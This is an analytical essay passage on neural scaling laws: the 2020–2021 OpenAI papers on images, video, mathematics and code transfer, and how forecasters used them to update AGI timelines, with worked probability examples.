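Each additional break adds three fitted constants, and with enough breaks the formula can match any smooth curve. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for the formula, which also has to predict results it was not fitted to, as it did for the 2020 video models. But a break well beyond the largest model measured may leave almost no sign in the data below it. Suppose the exponent is 0.10 in all the measured models and drops to 0.05 just beyond them. Another thousandfold increase in compute will then lower the reducible loss by 29% instead of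 the predicted 50%.

Bends in scaling curves also appear in language modelling. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits the loss with a constant and two power-law terms, and notes that even a simplified mathematical model of scaling requires this form. As compute grows, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the remaining loss falls more slowly.

### Uneven improvement

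A smooth average can also hide different rates of progress on different material. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 language models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, divided equally among three training datasets. They compared the losses on two kinds of text with the formula

G(C) = γ × C^(β₁ − β₂)

where G is the loss on the text of interest divided by the loss on a reference text, γ sets the initial gap, β₁ is the exponent for the reference and β₂ is the exponent for the text of interest. If the two exponents are equal, the relative gap never closes, even though both losses keep falling.

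On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gaps narrowed with scale. Models trained on openly licensed material began 29% behind in the humanities relative to science and mathematics, and came within 5% at the largest scale. With one of the web datasets, this gap narrowed only from 21% to 12%.

Regional varieties of English did not converge in the same way. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canadian texts but widened by 0.3 to 0.8 for Nigerian texts and 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lankan ones. The gap for Singaporean texts hardly changed. Across ten varieties, the rate of improvement correlated strongly with the number of English speakers online in each country (0.82 to 0.84). This fits the idea that exponents depend on the data, but other differences between the ten countries could also explain the correlation.

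Different exponents also mean that the average loss cannot follow an exact power law. Suppose a test contains equal amounts of two kinds of text that start with the same reducible loss, one with an exponent of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Over the first 10,000-fold increase in compute, the average reducible loss falls as if its exponent were 0.14. Over the next 10,000-fold increase, it falls as if the exponent were 0.12, because the text that improves more slowly accounts for more of the remaining loss. Such a slight bend would be hard to notice on a graph, so the average can look nearly straight even when the loss falls at very different rates on different kinds of text.

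The method of testing also affects how smoothly loss changes with scale. Scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss when Held and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of the answer's letter alone, but 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. The best accuracy hardly changed between the two methods.

### Power laws and intelligence

The theories make a power law less surprising when a large network learns from varied data. Sharma and Kaplan found clear power laws in student networks trained to imitate random functions, a task with no practical use. Jones's networks, which could only play Hex, improved predictably until they played it perfectly.

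Finding a power law in a new kind of data is weak evidence that scaling leads to general intelligence if the power law was expected anyway. Suppose the chance of finding one is 95% if scaling leads to general intelligence and 90% if it does not. Finding one then multiplies the odds that scaling leads to general intelligence by only 1.06, while failing to find one halves those odds. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever people expect a power law either way.

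The more general the explanation of power laws, the less another power law reveals about intelligence in particular. But it should not be dismissed entirely as evidence about intelligence, because none of the theories has passed a demanding test on large language models. A general explanation also gives forecasters more reason to expect steady improvement in a domain that nobody has yet measured. That improvement is in predicting the domain's data, though, and the theories do not specify which abilities come with it.

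## How much the results added to the case for shorter timelines

The scaling argument for earlier AGI starts from the measured trend that loss falls predictably with scale, whatever the data. Its other premises are that lower loss brings new abilities, that these carry over to tasks with little data of their own, and that developers will keep getting more compute. The conclusion is that AGI will arrive sooner than it would if progress depended on new ideas.

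Kaplan et al. and the GPT-3 team had already provided evidence for parts of this argument by the summer of 2020. The table compares that evidence with what the two later papers added.

| Premise | Language results by mid-2020 | October 2020 paper | February 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls predictably with scale | Power laws for parameters, data and compute, which GPT-3 continued | The same kind of curve with a constant added | A power law for transfer when Python is scarce |
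| This holds for any data | Different kinds of text only | Pictures, video, captioned pictures and generated mathematics | Python code |
| A lower loss brings ability | GPT-3 learned tasks from examples in its prompt | Object recognition in very small pictures, and accuracy on generated problems | No test |
| Ability carries over to tasks with little data | GPT-3's scores with a few examples | Pretraining helped large models to classify pictures | A direct measurement, but only of loss |
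| Compute keeps growing | No test | No test | No test |

The October paper mainly supports the premise about other kinds of data, and the February paper mainly supports the premise about scarce data. The February experiments also count slightly against the first premise, because Hernandez and colleagues could not find a good formula for models trained on Python from scratch, though they thought more careful tuning would have produced one.

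### From a curve to a date

A loss curve can't be used to forecast when AGI will arrive without knowing what loss AGI requires. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made this point in *The Direct Approach*, quoted in *What I Read* (2023). They wrote that scaling laws can help predict loss from compute and data, but that forecasting when AI will reach a given level of performance also requires a way to interpret the loss. The two OpenAI papers did not provide a way to do this.

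*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's follow-up from May 2022, gives one reason why the relation between loss and ability may be uneven. A language model memorises an enormous number of facts before it becomes worthwhile to learn reasoning, because memorising facts reduces the loss a lot, while correct reasoning only occasionally helps to predict the next token.

If so, the abilities that matter most for AGI come late and account for little of the fall in loss. That is a reason to keep scaling even when a curve looks nearly flat, as the ImageNet test had also suggested. But it also makes any date estimated from the curve less trustworthy, because a small error in the predicted loss could mean a large error in ability.

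Predicting a date also requires a forecast of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute in the largest training runs doubles every year. According to the October fits, halving the reducible loss takes about 59 times as much compute for mathematics, 140 times for video and 1,000 times for 32 × 32 pictures. At that growth rate, these increases would take about 6, 7 and 10 years. If compute quadrupled every year, they would take half as long. The assumed growth rate therefore affects the date as much as the measured exponent does, and neither paper estimated it.

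In the original 2020 essay, Gwern argued that money would not stop the trend soon. The essay puts the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million and the cost of models with trillions of parameters at perhaps $10 million to $100 million, even without gains in efficiency. Two years later, Gwern listed events that could interrupt the growth of compute. The most worrying was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could damage the island's chip factories and set chip progress back by several years. Gwern thought that would rule out forecasts of AGI by 2029, so a war could change a forecaster's dates even if every curve in the two papers was correct.

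### What forecasters believed before October 2020

Irpan shortened his AGI timelines in August 2020, before either paper came out. He made the date by which he saw a 10% chance of AGI ten years earlier and moved his 50% date from 2050 to 2045, but left his 90% date at 2070. He did this partly because he had decided to be less certain, since machine learning had surprised him more often than he expected, and not always by advancing faster. He had also raised his estimate of compute's share of the progress towards AGI to 65%, after guessing in 2015 that compute and better algorithms would each account for half.

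Two doubts kept Irpan from shortening his timelines further. He thought learning without human labels might be far harder outside language, because language is made of parts that combine in regular ways and other data may not be. He also thought transfer learning had progressed more slowly than expected. The October and February papers happened to test these two points, so his post is a good guide to what a careful reader could have learned from them.

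Labels raised a practical doubt because collecting ten times as many takes roughly ten times the work, while a developer can make a model ten times larger without hiring ten times as many people. Irpan estimated from the scaling studies available in 2020 that a model ten times larger would need 4 to 50 times as much data. If people had to label all of it, progress would soon become unaffordable.

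The October models learned from pictures and video without labels, and their loss kept falling. The ImageNet test showed that at least some useful visual ability came with the lower loss, though the models still needed labelled pictures to use it. This answers part of Irpan's doubt. The February result is less reassuring about transfer, because the value of pretraining grew slowly with model size, and the result covered only one pair of domains, so it could not show how common the pattern is.

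Gwern's essay had already made generality part of the case for scaling. It drew on OpenAI's music model Jukebox, which came out weeks before GPT-3, and on image models, game-playing agents and a robot hand trained in simulation. Rohin Shah summarised the hypothesis similarly in the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly publication on AI safety research, writing that once researchers find an architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, they can train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge.

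Gwern's examples came from different teams, which had used different architectures and training methods and had often reported only their successes. Henighan and colleagues applied nearly the same network and the same objective to each kind of data and measured the whole scaling curve. Their October results were cleaner evidence, but they added little for someone who had already found Gwern's list persuasive in May.

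### What forecasters made of the two papers

People interested in AI timelines noticed the October paper within days of its release. Gwern linked to it on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, on 29 October 2020. Henighan and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a draft report on AI timelines that year, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano for discussions and feedback. They also credit Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, with advocating a broad study of scaling laws for generative models. His advocacy shows that he thought generality was worth testing, but none of this is evidence that the results changed his timeline or anyone else's.

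The fullest response from people concerned with timelines was Asya Bergal's summary of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter. She concluded that most generative models, not just text models, probably follow smooth power laws. She was surprised that the best model size grew with compute in the same way for every kind of data, and thought something more fundamental might explain it. Later work on counting and warm-up has weakened the evidence for that shared pattern.

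Bergal's main question was how loss relates to performance on tasks that people care about. She was very unsure whether any fine-tuned generative model that developers had the data to train would be transformative, even with five orders of magnitude more compute. The October fit for video predicted that this much compute would remove about 80% of the reducible loss. Bergal could accept that prediction and still not know whether the resulting model would change the economy.

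Shah speculated about AGI more directly. He was struck by how well the laws fitted the data, even for mathematics, which intuitively requires reasoning. He took this to suggest that ability increases smoothly even on such tasks, and that "reasoning" is only a name for a certain level of ability. Someone could object that a network reasons only when it runs a procedure that always gives the right answer, but Shah replied that people usually do not meet that standard either.

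He acknowledged that the models had not yet reached a level that anyone would call reasoning. He thought the trend might still break and ability might then jump, but he would not bet on it. His argument helps answer people who thought that reasoning needed a different kind of machine. It does not show how soon AGI will come, because smooth progress can still take a long time. The experiment was also limited evidence for his argument, since the models could have memorised many of the easier problems.

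In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden projected how well larger versions of GPT-3 would do on standard tests. He warned that neither the January nor the October scaling laws directly predicted such scores. He took the results of eight GPT-3 models on 11 categories of task, rescaled them so that zero meant random guessing and one meant the best possible result, and plotted them against each model's loss. He then used the January law for language to estimate the loss of larger models.

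Performance improved at similar rates in most categories, with three exceptions. On arithmetic and unscrambling letters, the models made no progress at first, then improved very quickly. On a test designed to fool language models, performance had barely begun to improve even with the full GPT-3. Finnveden extended the other trends both as straight lines and as S-shaped curves, because it was unclear from the data when improvement would slow down.

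This linked loss to ability more directly than anything in the October paper, and it used only text. Finnveden turned to other kinds of data when he considered what developers would do once text ran short. The largest public collection of web text contained a little over a trillion tokens. Training on the pixels of online video could add an enormous amount of data, though he expected a model to learn less from each byte. The October paper gave some support to the idea that a Transformer can keep learning from video, but it did not test whether this makes a model better at tasks involving language.

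Finnveden also explained how Cotra's draft report uses scaling laws. The report's central model first estimates how many parameters a network would need to match a person at a task, then uses scaling laws to estimate how many training samples such a network needs. It multiplies the number of samples by the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse.

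For GPT-3 the horizon is one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. Finnveden suggested that learning how to learn might have a horizon 100,000 times longer, or about seven hours. A network of the same size would then need 100,000 times as much compute to train. The October results make it more reasonable to use one rule for the number of samples needed across different kinds of data. But every model in that study learned to predict the next token, so the results provide no evidence about long horizons, which affect the estimate much more.

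The later correction to the best model size had a clearer effect on timelines than either paper. Shah argued in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast that developers could now get better results from the same compute, so forecasters who extrapolate from past progress should shorten their timelines unless they had expected an even larger gain. The effect on a method like Cotra's was less simple, because a network with a given number of parameters now seemed to need much more compute.

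By a rough calculation, the original rule for language makes a trillion-parameter model the best choice for a compute budget of about 9,000 petaflop-days. Training the same model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.4 million petaflop-days, or about 150 times as much. The same finding can thus move a forecast earlier if the forecaster starts from past progress, or later if the forecaster starts from the size of the human brain.

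Forecasters also discussed whether fine-tuning could bring AGI closer, after Lu and colleagues adapted a mostly frozen GPT-2 to new tasks. If the data a model needs is proportional to the number of parameters being trained, training a thousandth of the parameters might take only a thousandth of the data. But someone still has to pretrain the whole network, and each fine-tuning step still runs every layer. Fine-tuning on less data would make an existing powerful model more useful, but it would not bring forward the date when a developer could afford to pretrain such a model.

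None of the forecasters named here said that either paper had changed their date for AGI. In a 2022 follow-up, Gwern wrote that the curves had not bent and predicted that deep learning would next succeed with video. But he based that prediction on video generators that had already shown that the problem was the amount of computing required, and he wrote mostly about recent models such as PaLM, Flamingo and Gato.

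### One result or five

A reader could count the two papers as five successes, in images, video, captioned images, mathematics and transfer to Python. That count is less reasonable the more likely the five were to succeed or fail together.

The papers had overlapping author lists, and every experiment used a Transformer that learned to predict the next token. The data also overlapped. The video models used the same compression network as one set of image models, and the team had trained that network on frames from the videos. The captioned images combined the 32 × 32 format of another set of image models with GPT-3's text tokens.

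Results can also agree only because they share methods, as may have happened with the estimates of the best model size. Hestness and colleagues had already found power laws in 2017, so a new one in 2020 was not a great surprise.

However, the experiments could have failed. A Transformer that did well on 1,024 tokens of text might have struggled with 4,096 tokens of video, as the smallest video models did. Henighan's team also found in early experiments that a single model did poorly when it had to generate both pictures from captions and captions from pictures, so they trained separate models for each direction. The published curves describe designs that worked, after some reasonable alternatives had failed.

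Mathematics differed most from the other domains, because solving an equation takes a procedure. The loss fell even on problems harder than those in training, which counts against the view that large networks only imitate surface patterns. Someone who held that view could have predicted smooth progress on pictures but none on the harder problems.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many independent successes the results count as, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose someone initially gives a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, to the hypothesis that scaling existing methods leads to AGI. Suppose also that the probability of finding a smooth power law in a new domain is 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.7 if it is false. Each independent success then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29.

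| How the reader counts the results | Factor by which the odds grow | Chance that scaling leads to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| One result | 1.29 | 30% |
| Two independent results | 1.65 | 36% |
| Five independent results | 3.51 | 54% |

The same evidence barely moves a reader who counts it as one result, but leads a reader who counts it as five to think the hypothesis more likely than not. Suppose also that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2045 if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The overall chance of AGI by 2045 then rises from 42.5% to 45% for the first reader and to 57% for the second.

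Counting the results as one or two independent pieces of evidence is easier to defend than counting them as five. After images had followed the scaling law, few people would have expected captioned images of the same size to deviate from it, and video frames compressed by the same network are not very different from compressed images. Mathematics is the best candidate for a second independent result, but it is only partly independent because a fault in the fitting method would have affected all the results.

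With the same numbers, a failure is three times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true, so a failure would have cut the probability from 25% to 10%. The experiment was therefore worth doing even though most informed people expected it to succeed.

Transfer is hard to fit into this calculation because it concerns a different premise. Suppose an argument has four premises, each with a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The conclusion then has a 24% chance. Raising one premise to 80% brings the conclusion to 27%, and proving that premise brings it only to 34%. Evidence for a neglected premise can raise the conclusion's probability more than a fifth confirmation of one that people already accept, but the increase from any single premise is limited while the others stay in doubt.

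### Reasons for a larger or smaller update

Some of the forecasters gave a reason to care less about pictures and video. Irpan wrote that a system arguably needs only text to pass for a person. Finnveden, discussing Cotra's model, similarly thought that working only on language would not limit a system much, since other programs could already turn pictures and sound into text fairly well. If they were right, the curve for language was the one that mattered, and the October paper mostly confirmed a premise that the argument didn't need.

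This objection is strongest for office work, much of which is reading and writing, and weaker for jobs such as stacking shelves. It also depends on there being enough text to train on. If text runs out, whether models can learn from video matters even to a forecaster who cares only about language.

The premise about scarce data also deserved more attention than it received. Hernandez and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2, had practised for more than 10,000 years of playing time, and that AlphaZero had played 140 million games of Go. People need far less practice because they use what they have learned elsewhere. Many jobs have no simulator and no large record of past work. Some useful data, such as judgements of which summary of a text is better, can come only from people and is expensive to collect.

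The February paper showed that transfer grows predictably in one setting, but the evidence does not extend to most jobs. Hernandez and colleagues did not know whether the pattern would hold when a model learns from labels or from trial and error, both of which may be necessary for a system that has to act in the world.

Bergal pointed out this gap when the newsletter covered the October paper alongside a study of reinforcement learning. She said scaling works well in domains with practically unlimited data, but data in robotics are severely limited and progress there still depends on better algorithms. The reinforcement learning study found that the amount of practice agents needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari games and every four to nine months on some simulated control tasks. Larger models were not the main cause of these improvements.

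Those figures suggest that new algorithms could ease a shortage of data without transfer. Bergal also suggested that AI systems trained where data are plentiful might eventually improve the algorithms for domains where data are scarce, faster than people could. If that happens, the argument depends more on a model being good at research than on its knowledge of text carrying over directly to robots. Neither OpenAI paper tested this possibility.

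Defenders of a larger update can reply that counting likelihoods leaves out the broader lesson. Henighan and colleagues suggested that researchers often change the algorithm to fix a specific weakness in current systems, when many abilities might lie on a spectrum and become achievable with greater scale. Someone who accepted this would stop treating each missing ability as a separate research problem with its own delay, which could shorten their timeline considerably.

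Later events partly support this view. Large Transformers became good at mathematics, writing code and interpreting pictures, without a separate kind of network for each. But developers also changed how the models learn and how long they work on an answer, and video models remained much less useful than language models for several years. A forecaster who expected the same curve to bring the same practical progress in every domain would have been right that large networks could work in all of them, but wrong about the order and timing.

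How much the papers should have shortened someone's timeline therefore depended mostly on whether that person had thought language was a special case. Either way, the reader had to guess how loss relates to useful work, so it would have been hard to justify shortening a timeline by several years based on these two papers alone.

### The evidence forecasters use in late 2026

As of October 2026, forecasters rely mainly on measurements closer to the work an AGI would have to do. One is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Others are how much AI speeds up programming and research inside the companies that build it, and how much customers pay for AI systems.

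These measures avoid much of the problem that Barnett and Besiroglu described, because a forecaster does not have to infer from a loss in nats what work a model can do. But time horizons depend on which tasks the testers choose, and tasks with a clear right answer are easier to score than most jobs. Developers often measure the gains in coding speed themselves. Revenue depends on prices and marketing as well as ability, and it can grow quickly while models still cannot do many kinds of work.

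Loss curves for pictures, video and mathematics now play little direct part in these forecasts. Much as in 2020, developers still fit them to small models to decide how large a model to train and on how much data, as the driving-video projects did. The curves also affect the forecasts indirectly. Companies keep paying for the compute that the forecasts assume, partly because they expect a larger training run to produce a better model.
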